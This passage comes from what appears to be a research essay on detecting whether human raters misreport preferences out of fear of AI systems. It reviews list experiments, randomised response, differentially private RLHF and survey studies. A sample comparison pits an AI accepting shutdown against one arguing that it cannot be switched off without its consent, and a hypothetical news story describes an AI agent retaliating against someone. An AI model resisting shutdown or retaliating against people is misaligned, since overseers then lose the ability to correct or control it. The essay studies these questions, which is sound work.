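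The list experiment did little better. The control group reported doing an average of 1.54 of four things, such as discussing politics with friends. The treatment group, whose list also included voting yes, averaged 2.11. The difference implies that 56% voted yes and 44% no, more than 20 points from the truth. A more elaborate statistical model reduced the average error across counties to 15–18 points, compared with 23–25 for the direct question.

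In the treatment group, 5% said they had done all five things, while only 2% of the control group said they had done all four. Anyone who has done all five has also done the four on the control group's list, so in a sound experiment the 5% should be no higher than the 2%. Either the extra statement changed people's other answers or some of them misreported the count.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested two other methods, and both came closer than the list experiment. One was an endorsement experiment, which compares support for the same thing with and without a sensitive name or cause attached. They asked people's opinion of the governor and told half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. Its estimates missed by 3 to 8 points on average. Randomised response, in which chance alters some answers at a known rate, missed by 2 to 5 points. However, only about 2% of people failed to answer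 the list question, compared with 13% for randomised response and 19% for the direct question. These results come from a single vote, and the pressure on voters presumably came from other people's disapproval, not from anyone who could punish them.

Blair and colleagues' review is much broader, comparing direct and list estimates in 264 experiments, but it mostly lacks true answers to check them against. On average, people asked directly overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points and understated their opposition by 8. The researchers were surprised to find almost no gap on racial and religious prejudice. They also judged 98 of the experiments so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

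Small changes in a question's wording can affect how much direct and list estimates differ. In one study, the two methods gave similar estimates of how many Kenyans had received money from politicians. But the list estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money was much higher than the direct one. Raters might similarly admit that a system makes them nervous but deny that it has ever changed their answers.

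Two tests of whether the assumptions hold gave very different results, but the tests measure different things. Of the 166 experiments that Blair and colleagues could check, 160 passed a test for impossible patterns like the one in Mississippi. An and Liu applied the second test to experiments from five published articles, and most failed. A list can undercount badly without producing an impossible pattern, and the Russian lists showed few other signs of trouble. Blair and colleagues also expect that they missed many failed experiments because researchers tend not to publish them.

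An and Liu instead propose asking everyone three related questions and inferring the hidden view from the pattern of answers. This works only if the three answers are independent among people who hold the same true view. Fear would probably violate that condition, because a frightened rater would shift all three answers in the same direction.

List experiments can still correct mistakes about why people hold an opinion. Earlier studies used direct questions to argue that the growth of social welfare in China increased trust in local officials. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) found the same correlation in direct answers, but it disappeared or even reversed in a list experiment from a different survey. Similarly, if a developer finds that long-serving raters especially favor answer B, those raters may only be more careful about what they say. Li, Lü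 and colleagues also found that previous studies disagreed about which people falsify their answers, for instance on whether age matters, so the developer has no reliable profile of a frightened rater to look for.

### Language models as respondents

The only list experiments related to AI so far use language models as respondents. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The control list had two true statements and two false ones, such as that dolphins are mammals and that the Earth is flat. The longer list added a statement that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. For each topic, each model answered 100 times with each list.

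All three models gave higher counts when the list included mass surveillance. Claude and Gemini also did so for the other topics, but GPT-5 did not. When asked yes-or-no questions, Claude approved of none of the statements, while Gemini and GPT-5 approved only of surveillance. Adding a placebo statement, that the Sun rises in the west, did not change the counts.

Chupilkin takes the difference between formats as a sign of hidden approval, while cautioning that language models don't have beliefs in the human sense. But any capable model agrees with exactly two of the four control statements, so a count of 3 reveals that it also agrees with the fifth. A model trying to hide its approval would therefore have had as much reason to do so in the list as in a direct question. A simpler explanation is that training has taught models to avoid openly endorsing torture but not to adjust a count.

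The placebo was also a weak check. It showed that the models don't automatically report a higher number for a longer list, but it couldn't reveal deflation, because models never agree that the Sun rises in the west and so there was no agreement to undercount. Castro was a better placebo because more than half of Russians said they supported him.

None of this is evidence about human raters, because a hundred answers from one model resemble one person answering a hundred times, and the model has no job to lose. The experiment may be more useful to developers who replace some of their raters with AI models, since it is an easy way to test whether a model's judgments depend on the format of the question.

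### A list for raters

The list could consist of the comparisons themselves. Each rater reads several pairs of answers, marks none of them, and reports only how many times she preferred the answer on the left. The control group sees the first four pairs below and the treatment group sees all five, in random order.

| Question to the system | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| How do I make lentil soup? | Four short sentences | A full page with tips |
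| How do I repot a fern? | A full page with tips | Four short sentences |
| What can I see in Lisbon in a day? | A fixed timetable | Ideas to choose from |
| What should I call my boat? | A pun | A dignified name |
| What should happen if your operators decide to switch you off? | Accepts the decision and offers to help (answer A) | Argues that nobody should do so without its consent (answer B) |

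The soup and fern pairs are chosen so that a rater who likes short answers picks left for one and right for the other, which keeps her count near the middle. Blair and colleagues report that choosing items this way and mixing popular items with unpopular ones can cut the variance by 40% to 55%. The developer would have to test the Lisbon and boat pairs beforehand and adjust them until about 70% of raters preferred the left answer in one and about 30% did in the other.

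Suppose the soup and fern pairs each split evenly, with a correlation of −0.6 between them. The control group then averages 2.0, and only about 2% of raters prefer the left in all four pairs. With 1,000 raters in each group, the margin is about 7.5 points. But the developer shouldn't balance the pairs perfectly, because if every rater's harmless preferences added up to 2, a count of 3 would reveal a vote for A, as it would in Chupilkin's lists.

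A third group should see a placebo list. Its fifth pair is harmless, and about 70% of raters prefer the left option when asked directly. Suppose the placebo list and the shutdown list both average 2.55. Both averages imply 55%, but the placebo figure should be about 70%. If both lists undercount equally, the true figure for A is also about 70%.

The main weakness of this design is that the company may know each rater's tastes. The researchers in China could choose statements that no official could check, but a company that has recorded thousands of a rater's earlier choices may be able to predict that she likes short answers and fixed timetables. If it expects a count of 2 and she enters 3, it can make a good guess about the fifth pair. Statements about life outside work, such as being a morning person, would be harder to predict, but the one about shutdown would then stand out. That could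 increase undercounting, as Frye and colleagues found when they placed Putin and Castro among miscellaneous statements rather than among other leaders.

Reusing the list with the same rater is also risky. If a rater sees the four harmless pairs in March and all five in April, anyone with both counts can subtract one from the other to infer the rater's answer on the shutdown pair. A small workforce would soon run out of raters who haven't seen the list. The double list eases this shortage a little because it cuts the variance by about half. Every rater counts through two different sets of pairs, with the shutdown pair in only one of them.

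Even a well-designed list addresses only the fear of being identified, by making answers harder to trace. A rater may not trust the count to hide his answer, and some raters don't care whether anyone can identify them. The lonely user who wants to keep his companion worries about the combined result across raters, which is what a list experiment measures. If he prefers A, he can protect his companion by entering a count one lower than the true count.

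The gap between list and direct answers would reflect politeness as well as fear. Finding no gap wouldn't prove that everyone was honest, because fear of the system and fear of the employer could cancel each other out.

A developer couldn't use list experiments to collect ordinary training data. The public data set on which Wu trained reward models has about 160,000 comparisons, and asking 2,000 raters about each would take 320 million counts. It would be more realistic to audit a few questions in which the system seems to have a stake. Suppose the list experiment estimates that 70% of raters prefer A, give or take 9 points, but only 42% report preferring it. Then between about 31% and 47% of those who prefer A are misreporting. The developer would know that fear or politeness had probably turned a majority for A into a reported majority for B. At the central estimate, 48% of the recorded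 votes for B would be false, but the developer couldn't correct them because the counts don't show which ones they are.

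## Can random noise protect raters' answers and still train a reward model?

Unlike a list experiment, randomised response gives developers a training label for every comparison. Some labels are changed at random, at a known rate, so no single label proves what a rater thinks, and the developer corrects for the changes. Researchers have proved that reward models can learn from such labels and have tested this on existing preference data, but never with frightened raters. The evidence on whether people trust the method comes from surveys.

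### A spinner that only the rater sees

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) introduced the method for questions that people evade. The respondent spins a spinner that points to Group A with a known probability and to Group B otherwise, and says only whether it points to her own group. The interviewer can't see the spinner, so a "yes" could come from a member of either group. Warner also described a mathematically equivalent version in which the spinner points to "true" or "false" and the respondent states her group truthfully or falsely to match.

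The second version suits raters better. Suppose each rater spins privately before every comparison. With probability a = 75% the spinner lands on "true" and she records the answer she prefers. Otherwise she records the other one. If 70% of raters prefer A in the shutdown case, the share of recorded answers that say A is:

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%

The developer then works backwards:

estimated share = (observed share − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1) = (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 70%

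Dividing by 0.5 doubles any sampling error in the observed share. For the same precision as honest direct answers, the developer needs about 4.6 times as many raters. In Warner's example, with an evenly split population, it takes 400 people instead of 100. A list experiment needs far more raters than randomised response. The one with 2,000 raters had a margin of error of about 9 points, which randomised response would match with about 480.

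A recorded answer of A is still evidence about the rater. Someone who knows the design and the 70% figure would put the chance that she prefers A at 87.5% if her recorded answer is A, and at 44% if it is B, so she still has some reason to lie. If she prefers A, her recorded answer will be A 75% of the time if she follows the rules and 25% of the time if she acts as though she preferred B. Lying therefore lowers her risk of having A recorded by 50 percentage points, compared with 100 for a direct question, so the noise halves the left-hand side of the inequality that determines when a rater falsifies. That would be enough to make mildly worried raters honest, but not very frightened ones.

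More noise would reassure more raters. When a is 55%, the incentive to lie falls to a tenth of its original size, but the developer needs about 120 times as many raters. These figures assume that the punishment depends only on the record. An owner who understood the noise might also hesitate to punish anyone on such weak evidence.

### Coins, house numbers and birthdays

In the forced-response variant, chance sometimes determines the answer. A rater might flip two coins. If the first lands heads, she answers honestly. If it lands tails, she records A or B depending on the second coin. A quarter of the answers are forced As and a quarter are forced Bs, which gives the same probabilities as Warner's spinner at 75%.

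Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, ran this variant online in a way that didn't require respondents to trust a computer to randomize fairly. Respondents saw twelve numbered fields and picked one in their heads. They then clicked a button that revealed an instruction in every field, and followed the one in the field they had picked. Each instruction was either to answer the question or to tick "yes" or "no" regardless of the true answer. The website had a record of where each instruction was, but not of which field the respondent had picked.

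In an unrelated-question variant, respondents thought of an acquaintance's house number. If its first digit was between 1 and 5, which happens about 78% of the time, they answered the sensitive question. Otherwise they answered a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in an even-numbered month.

The crosswise model asks a rater two questions at once, and she reports only whether her answers are the same or different. The questions might be "Is answer A better?" and "Was your mother born in January, February or March?" If she prefers A and her mother was born in June, she reports "different". About three-quarters of the raters who prefer A would say "different", compared with about a quarter of those who prefer B. Counting "different" as a vote for A and "same" as a vote for B would therefore record each rater's preference correctly about 75% of the time.

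The crosswise model is attractive because nobody has to give a false answer and neither reply looks like a confession. But a rater who did the arithmetic would notice that "same" is safer for her. The design also fails against anyone who knows her mother's birthday. She would need a new harmless question for every comparison, because repeating the birthday question would reverse either all of her answers or none of them.

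### Training on altered labels

Computer scientists use the same flip to provide label differential privacy, which limits how much a recorded label reveals about the true one. A number called epsilon sets the limit. Any given record can be at most e^epsilon times as likely under one true label as under the other. With a at 75%, a rater who prefers A produces a recorded A three times as often as a rater who prefers B (75% against 25%), so e^epsilon is 3 and epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. One record can therefore change a reader's odds that a rater prefers A by at most a factor of 3, whatever the reader believed beforehand. A smaller epsilon means more noise and more protection.

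If a developer ignored the noise, the reward model would learn from a 60% majority for A instead of a 70% one. A would still lead in reward, but by 0.41 instead of 0.85. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) gives a training loss that removes this bias. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) presents a similar loss in a form that shows its connection to surveys.

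In ordinary training, a recorded A counts as 1 and a recorded B as 0. The corrected loss first applies Warner's formula to each record. When a is 75%, a recorded A counts as (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5, and a recorded B as (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −0.5. If 60 of 100 records say A, the total is 60 × 1.5 − 40 × 0.5 = 70, the number of raters who actually prefer A.

Chowdhury and colleagues' algorithm goes through the comparisons once and adjusts the reward model slightly after each. A flipped label pushes the model the wrong way, but on average the adjustments point in the right direction and are 2a − 1 times as long as they would be without noise, which here means half as long. A developer can also look for the weights that make the corrected loss as small as possible over all the comparisons at once. For that method, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in the reward model is at most roughly:

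constant × (e^epsilon + 1) / (e^epsilon − 1) × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of weights the model has to learn. The middle term is the factor by which the noise multiplies the bound. At an epsilon of ln 3 it equals (3 + 1) / (3 − 1) = 2, so the bound doubles, and it takes four times as many comparisons to bring it back down. (The figure of 4.6 for the shutdown case is higher because the raters are not evenly split.) The one-pass algorithm has a different bound, but the noise multiplies it by the same factor. Chowdhury and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid an increase in error of about this size if each label is protected this way before the developer sees it.

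The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if the developer trained only the last layer of a language model. The constant also grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the algorithm only on artificial data, with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons and at most ten weights.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, trained a small language model on real preference data. They took 38,821 comparisons, had a computer flip labels at random, and trained a reward model that allowed for the flips. Their pessimistic algorithm lowers the reward of answers unlike those in the data, and lowers it more when there is more noise. This is meant to keep the language model from being trained towards high scores based on little evidence.

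In their analysis, n noisy labels are about as useful as (2a − 1)² × n clean ones. The table shows the results of this formula for their data, along with the win rates they reported on held-out comparisons.

| Epsilon | Labels left unflipped | Most that one record can multiply the odds | Equivalent number of clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1 | about 100 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
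| 2.0 | 88% | 7.4 | about 22,500 | 60.7% |

The model had a win rate of 53.8% before any training on preferences, so the strongest protection left nothing useful to learn. A model trained on the original labels reached 70.4%. Some of that gap may come from the training method rather than the noise, because Wu and colleagues trained that model without a separate reward model. They didn't test an epsilon of ln 3, at which the data would be worth about 9,700 clean labels.

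Adding noise would cost a developer much less than a list experiment. Protecting a data set of 160,000 comparisons at an epsilon of ln 3 would take about 640,000 labels to keep the same accuracy, compared with 320 million counts from lists. At a dollar each, the extra labels would cost $480,000. If only 1% of the comparisons concern something the system seems to have a stake in, protecting just those would cost an extra $4,800.

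### Noise that comes too late

All of these results assume that the label was honest before the noise altered it. Suppose the rater clicks on an ordinary form and the company promises that its software will flip a quarter of the clicks. If she doesn't trust the software, she clicks B, as she would have without it. At a misreporting rate of 40%, 42% of the clicks are for A. The software changes that to 46%, and the formula recovers the original 42%, which still includes the misreporting caused by fear.

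It makes no mathematical difference whether the rater or the software randomly flips her answer, but it may matter a great deal to her. If she uses her own coin or spinner, she can see that only the randomized answer is sent. She can still misreport, though, by following the procedure as if she preferred B. The noise helps only if it reduces misreporting. If it lowered the misreporting rate from 40% to 20%, the estimate would rise to 56%, again showing a majority for A.

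Zhou and colleagues found that when someone tampers with a share of the labels, the resulting error doesn't shrink as the developer collects more data, and it is larger if the tampering comes after the noise. For example, if ten raters in every hundred switch from A to B before the flip, the estimate falls from 70% to 60%. If ten records in every hundred change from A to B after the flip, the observed share falls from 60% to 50%, and the correction doubles that 10-point drop, giving an estimate of 50%. In their bounds, late tampering multiplies the error it causes by the same factor of (e^epsilon + 1) / (e^epsilon − 1). They also report a difference between early and late tampering in experiments with GPT2-large, an older language model.

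A rater who spins "false" but can't bring herself to record the answer the rules require does twice as much damage as one who lies about her preference, because she changes her answer after the noise is applied rather than before.

In another form of label differential privacy, called the central model, the developer collects the true labels and adds noise only during training. This reduces accuracy less, and the loss shrinks much faster as the data grow, because the noise enters once instead of once per label. The central model protects raters from someone who has the finished reward model and tries to work out how they voted, but not from the company that holds the records or anyone who later obtains them, so a frightened rater would have no reason to change her answer.

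### Two hundred answers from one rater

The noise limits what one record reveals, but a rater's view can still show through many similar comparisons. Suppose she makes 200 comparisons about whether AI systems should accept human control, and always prefers the answer that accepts it. About 150 of her records will show that preference, give or take 12, compared with about 50 for a rater with the opposite view. The two raters are easy to tell apart, even though no single record proves either one's view. Even after 20 comparisons, someone who guessed her view from the majority of her records would be right about 99% of the time. In differential privacy, the epsilons add up, so 200 labels at 1.1 each give a total of 220.

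Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied how to protect everything a rater contributes. The simple solution is to divide epsilon equally among her m labels, so each flip gets epsilon/m. With a total epsilon of ln 3 and 200 labels, she would record her true preference only 50.14% of the time. Zhang and colleagues showed that for a fixed number of raters, the error bound then grows with the square root of m, so asking each rater more questions makes the reward model worse. By the formula for equivalent labels, all 200 of her answers together would be worth less than a single answer that records her true preference 75% of the time.

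The paper's own algorithm, AUP-RLHF, adds noise to the model's updates instead of flipping labels. At each training step it takes a batch of raters and works out how each rater's comparisons, on average, would change the model. It checks that most of these changes are similar, leaves out raters whose changes are far from the rest, averages the others and adds noise to the result. One rater's influence on the average is small, so a little noise is enough to hide it. With this method, the error bound falls as raters contribute more.

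Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on summaries of online posts, with 1,800 raters contributing 50 labels each and GPT-4 as the judge. With a total epsilon of 8, summaries from the trained Gemma-2-2B model beat those from its starting version 63% of the time. With an epsilon of 3, they won only 39% of the time, so training made the model worse. An epsilon of 8 is weak protection, since it allows a reader's odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000.

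AUP-RLHF also needs the true labels, so it is a form of the central model and does not address raters' fear of the company. If most raters answered out of fear, its outlier removal might discard the honest ones, although votes on a few shutdown questions among 50 comparisons would seldom make a rater an outlier.

A developer who wants to keep randomly flipping answers would do better to spread sensitive comparisons over many people. If each person rates only one comparison, the original privacy guarantee holds. That requires a large workforce, and raters would have to believe that the company won't connect their answers across projects.

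### Why people disobey the spinner

The method asks some raters to give false answers that make them look bad. A rater who prefers B has nothing to fear from an honest record, but a quarter of the time the spinner tells her to record A. If all such raters recorded B instead and everyone else obeyed the spinner, these refusals alone would lower the observed share of A answers from 60% to 52.5% and the estimated share of raters who prefer A from 70% to 55%.

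John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found across nine experiments that the noise made people worry that others would read an innocent response as an admission. As a result, in several of the experiments, randomized response produced lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions did, and some estimates were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way. A small change to the procedure that addressed the worry reduced the problem.

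A negative estimate shows that people broke the rules. If every rater recorded B whatever the spinner showed, the observed share of A would be zero and the formula would give (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −50%. Milder disobedience is harder to spot because the estimate is too low but still believable.

Höglinger and Jann's experiment is especially relevant to paid raters because its 6,505 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The workers played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus and could cheat by claiming a win they hadn't earned. In one game the computer recorded every roll, so the researchers knew who had cheated. In the other, workers predicted the roll in their heads, and the researchers could estimate the number of cheats because only one prediction in six should be right. The researchers then asked the workers, directly or with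 one of the three variants, whether they had reported honestly.

Forced response and the unrelated question didn't reduce misreporting, and forced response gave a slightly negative estimate of cheating in the game with recorded rolls. The crosswise model estimated cheating at about 15%, compared with 5% or less for the other methods. More of the workers who cheated admitted it under the crosswise model, but it also wrongly classified more honest workers as cheats. No variant did better overall than a direct question.

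This result limits how much weight to put on the Mississippi vote, where randomised response came closer to the truth than the other methods. The researchers there knew only the county totals, which can look right when errors in opposite directions cancel out. But unlike frightened raters, the workers had little to gain from extra protection, because they had already taken the bonus and the researchers had told them that their answers would not affect their pay.

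### Careless answers that look like honesty

The false admissions that Höglinger and Jann found also occurred outside dice games. A German online survey of 1,685 people included two questions to which almost everyone should have answered no. When asked directly, nobody reported having received a donor organ or having had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that is very rare in Germany. The crosswise model estimated that 8% had received an organ and 5% had had the disease.

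Careless answering is one possible explanation. As in a list experiment, people who answer at random pull the estimate towards 50%, so an estimate of 8% where the truth is zero would mean that 16% of people answered at random. In the German data, however, hurrying past the instructions accounted for only some of the errors. People may also have answered "yes" to a few of the harmless questions less often than the researchers assumed.

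For the shutdown question, carelessness would be most misleading when fear is strong. Suppose only 10% of raters report preferring A when asked directly, and the crosswise model doesn't make anyone more honest. If 16% of raters answered at random, the estimated share preferring A would still rise to about 16%. A developer might conclude that some raters had become willing to choose A, when the increase came only from random answers.

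The developer can test for careless answers with comparisons that have an obvious winner, such as a sensible answer against gibberish. If the noisy labels imply that 8% of raters prefer the gibberish, about 16% are answering at random, and the developer can correct the other estimates for that. The correction assumes that raters are equally careless on both kinds of comparison. The developer still can't identify which individual labels are careless.

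### What the rater has to understand

The mathematical guarantee holds whether or not the rater understands it, but her answer depends on what she believes. If she thinks the company can see her spinner, she will lie even though she is safe. If she misunderstands the instructions, she may record her true preference every time, which exposes her and makes the correction overshoot. If all the raters in the shutdown case did this, the observed share would be the true 70%, but the formula would return 90%.

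To follow the procedure willingly, a rater has to understand that a false record is useful, that the developer can recover the total without knowing any one answer, and that her own record will remain ambiguous. That is a lot to ask of someone paid by the task. Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2019), in *Too sophisticated even for highly educated survey respondents?*, warned that such formats demand more mental effort from respondents. Survey respondents answer a handful of sensitive questions this way, while a rater might face hundreds, and many people would presumably stop using the spinner long before the end.

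The people who read the records need to understand the procedure too. In the shutdown case, one in eight recorded votes for A comes from a rater who prefers B. A manager who sees only the letter A may still blame that rater, and a later system might do the same if it found the labels without a description of how they were collected. Her reluctance to record A would then be reasonable.

Even a good explanation wouldn't reassure the lonely user, because he is worried about the total that the formula recovers. He could ignore the spinner and record B every time.

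## Can fear be detected without asking a sensitive question?

List experiments and randomised response ask raters a sensitive question and then hide the answer. Other methods ask a harmless question and look for signs of fear in how the answers change when researchers put a different name on a proposal or tell people that someone else will read their replies. Almost all the evidence comes from political surveys. One study applied consistency checks to ratings of AI, but not to detect fear.

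### A proposal with someone's name on it

*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Imai and Blair, 2011) measured support in Afghanistan for the Taliban and for ISAF, the foreign military force fighting them, using an endorsement experiment, which varies the name attached to a proposal. Direct questions could have put people in danger. Interviews took place in public, with an average of three other people present, and the survey firm had to negotiate access to villages with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders.

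The researchers chose four proposals that both sides had publicly backed and that divided Afghan opinion, such as prison reform and direct elections to district councils. They randomly assigned 2,754 men in 204 villages to three groups. The first group heard each one described only as a recent proposal, the second as a recent proposal by the Taliban, and the third as a recent proposal by foreign forces. The rest of the wording was identical, and everyone answered on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

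Suppose prison reform scores 3.2 on average without a name and 3.6 with the Taliban's name. The name then raises the average by 0.4 points. One man's high score reveals little about his politics, because he may just want better prisons. One proposal gives only a rough estimate, so the researchers combined all four in a statistical model.

By this measure, 162 villages leaned towards the Taliban and 42 towards ISAF. Men who reported that ISAF had harmed them or their families supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban only slightly and did not increase support for ISAF.

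Lyall and colleagues interpret a higher score for the Taliban's version of a proposal as support, but it could also reflect fear. If a man says in front of his neighbours that he strongly disagrees with a Taliban proposal on prisons, he has publicly opposed the Taliban, whatever he thinks of the policy itself. In one district, where ISAF was still fighting to drive the Taliban out, many men refused to answer, and the researchers think they were afraid of the Taliban. The scores would also be an unreliable measure of fear, because some of the higher ones will come from sincere supporters.

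An endorser's name can also change how people understand the proposal. Imai, Bullock and Shapiro (2011), in *Statistical Analysis of Endorsement Experiments*, used the method with 6,000 people in Pakistan, some of whom heard that al-Qaida supported a polio vaccination plan. If those people rated the plan lower, they might have disliked al-Qaida, or its support might have made them suspicious of the vaccine. The researchers also recommend using proposals on which people have no strong opinion, presumably because a name is unlikely to sway anyone who has already decided.

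Higashijima and Shiraito (2021), in *Tutelary Power and Autocratic Legitimacy*, used both list and endorsement experiments in Kazakhstan, where Nursultan Nazarbayev had handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept much of his power. In the list experiment, estimated support was 66% for Tokayev and 44% for Nazarbayev. But in the endorsement experiment, which covered policies such as healthcare and green energy, people liked proposals about equally whether they came from Tokayev, Nazarbayev or both.

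The researchers conclude that Nazarbayev's involvement did not make the government more popular. That is plausible, but the result could also mean that people judged the policies on their merits and ignored the names. The analysis also used Tokayev's proposals as the baseline, so it could not detect fear that people felt equally toward both men. The list estimates have a separate problem because the survey firm mistakenly omitted the option of answering zero. In the worst case, support for Nazarbayev could not be distinguished from zero, though support for Tokayev remained clearly positive.

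Similarly, a developer who compares two systems that raters fear equally will find no difference.

### One answer, two authors and two readers

A developer could show raters the same answer, say on how to appeal a parking fine, and tell half of them that system X wrote it and half that system Y did. Raters may score the answer higher when it is attributed to X because they fear X, or because X has a good reputation and they assume it has checked the rules. This comparison alone can't separate fear from trust. It could also miss fear of a system that raters distrust, if fear raises the score as much as distrust lowers it.

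The developer can separate them by also varying who receives the score. Half the raters in each group learn that only outside researchers will receive their score, without their name, and the other half learn that system X will receive it with their name. The table gives invented average scores out of 10.

| Named author | Only outside researchers read the score | System X reads the score and the name |
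|---|---|---|
| System Y | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| System X | 5.8 | 7.2 |

When X can't see the scores, its name adds 0.8 points, which is the effect of trust and reputation. When X can see them, its name adds 1.8 points, which includes fear as well. The top row shows that raters also become 0.4 points more generous when X is reading about someone else's work, perhaps because any named audience makes them kinder. To find the extra generosity that appears only when X is both author and reader, the developer subtracts one audience effect from the other:

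(7.2 − 5.8) − (5.4 − 5.0) = 1.0

The calculation assumes that X's reputation adds 0.8 points whoever reads the score. It also needs many raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each of the four groups has 500 people, the margin of error is about 0.35 points. That is twice the margin for a simple comparison of the two audiences with the same 2,000 raters, so matching that comparison's precision would take four times as many people.

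Some of the extra 1.0 may be politeness rather than fear. Nass and colleagues ran an early version of this audience test and found that people rated a computer more kindly when they answered on that computer, although it couldn't harm them. Adding the politeness test from the first section, in which X reads the scores but can't act on them, would show how much is politeness. Raters also have to believe what they are told, so the developer should ask them afterwards who they thought would see their scores.

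The subtraction can remove too much when the subject matters to X. In the shutdown case, a rater who fears X may avoid answer A even if Y wrote both answers, because X could still learn from her choice that she thinks AI systems should accept being switched off. Part of her fear then appears in the top row, and the calculation subtracts it as ordinary generosity.

For such questions, comparing the audiences directly works better, as in the earlier comparison of raters with and without a reason to be afraid. With 500 raters in each group, a gap of 28 points in the share choosing A would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A choice between two lentil soup recipes can serve as a control, since the audience should hardly affect it. But the shutdown test, unlike the parking fine example, asks a sensitive question directly.

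Telling raters who will see their scores may itself create fear. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on misreporting, warns that methods meant to encourage honesty can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. A rater who had never thought about whether X might read her scores could start to worry when someone promises that it won't. Comparing these raters with a group told nothing about the audience would show whether this happens.

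### Frightening people for a study

The audience test works by giving some people a reason to be afraid. Lauren Young's experiment in Zimbabwe similarly used an exercise to induce fear, though only mild fear. Opposition supporters in that study could presumably decline more easily than a paid rater whose employer is running the research. A rater who fears for her job may agree to the study for the same reason that she misreports her preferences, so her consent means little unless someone outside the company recruits her and guarantees that she can refuse without penalty.

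If the message about X is false, the developer is also lying to raters, and if it is true, the developer is exposing them to the risk it wants to study. A compromise would be to pass the scores to a copy of X that has no memory and no access to other software, and then delete the scores. The message would be literally true, but it would still omit what makes the situation safe.

Researchers who deceive people normally explain the deception afterwards, but here the explanation could do lasting damage. A rater who learns that the company invented an audience has good reason to doubt its next promise of anonymity, and list experiments and randomised response depend on such promises. Colleagues who hear about the deception may become suspicious too.

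A safer experiment would reduce fear instead of increasing it. The developer would leave half the raters in their usual conditions and give the other half stronger protection, for instance by having an independent body collect their ratings and remove their names. Nobody would face a new threat, but the experiment couldn't show how people would react to a more frightening system.

In some cases researchers should drop the sensitive question. Lyall and colleagues asked Afghans how often they met foreign forces but, for security reasons, did not ask how often they met the Taliban.

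### Shanghai before and after a purge

Researchers don't have to frighten anyone if a frightening event happens during a survey. On 25 September 2006, Chinese state television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular chief in Shanghai, for corruption. Most foreign media described it as a power struggle. Interviewers for a national survey had spoken to 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement, and they spoke to 281 more afterwards.

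*Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2013) compared the two groups, using respondents elsewhere in China to allow for national trends. It looked at three statements that openly tested loyalty, such as "Following the government can never be wrong", and three less sensitive questions: how happy people were, whether courts always agreed with the government on major cases, and who had benefited most in the past ten years.

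After the announcement, agreement with the loyalty statements rose by 14% to 32% of a standard deviation. Happiness fell by 51% of a standard deviation, and belief in the courts' independence fell by 42%. People were not significantly more likely to name officials as the main beneficiaries, which they might have been if they had believed the corruption story. Jiang and Yang conclude that people professed more support for the government while privately feeling less.

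They also tested whether the loyalty statements were more sensitive. In 2013 they asked some people online for their own answers and others for the answers most people would give. The two sets of answers differed for all three loyalty statements and for none of the other questions.

Differences in the interviewers' ages allowed an unplanned test of whether respondents' answers depended on who was asking. Respondents might mistake an older interviewer for an official, but were unlikely to suspect a young student. Before the purge, there was no significant relationship between the interviewer's age and professed loyalty. After it, people professed more loyalty than expected when the interviewer was older. The study did not vary interviewers' ages experimentally, so older interviewers may have differed in other ways. But an interviewer's age is unlikely to change what someone privately thinks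 of the government, so this is some of the best evidence in the study that people were misreporting.

The indirect questions are harder to interpret. People may sincerely rally behind a government during a crisis while being unhappy about the crisis itself. Jiang and Yang found that after the purge, people who scored unexpectedly low on the indirect questions tended to score unexpectedly high on the loyalty statements. Concealment would produce this pattern, but so could anxiety that leads people to sincerely turn to authority.

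A developer could do something similar with ratings it already has. If a news story about an AI agent that retaliated against someone appeared halfway through a rating project, the developer could check whether votes for B rose in shutdown comparisons and whether raters became less willing to let the system handle their bank account. If both happened, the story probably didn't persuade raters that the system deserves more autonomy. Raters who hadn't heard the story would be a useful comparison, as the rest of China was for Shanghai.

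### Sorting people by their answers

The Shanghai method depends on which questions researchers consider sensitive. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020), which developed the index of unanswered questions that Shamaileh later criticised, acknowledges that its choice of sensitive questions was arbitrary. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) tries to identify the sensitive questions from the answers.

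One method is latent profile analysis, which assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answer to every question. It estimates the group sizes and typical answers that best explain the data. Supporters of a regime should answer favourably throughout, and open critics unfavourably. People who falsify their answers should resemble supporters on sensitive questions and critics on the rest. If such a group appears, the questions it answers like supporters are probably the sensitive ones.

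In a simulation of 1,000 respondents, the method classified 96% correctly. But the simulated respondents fell into three distinct types, as the method assumes, and real people may not.

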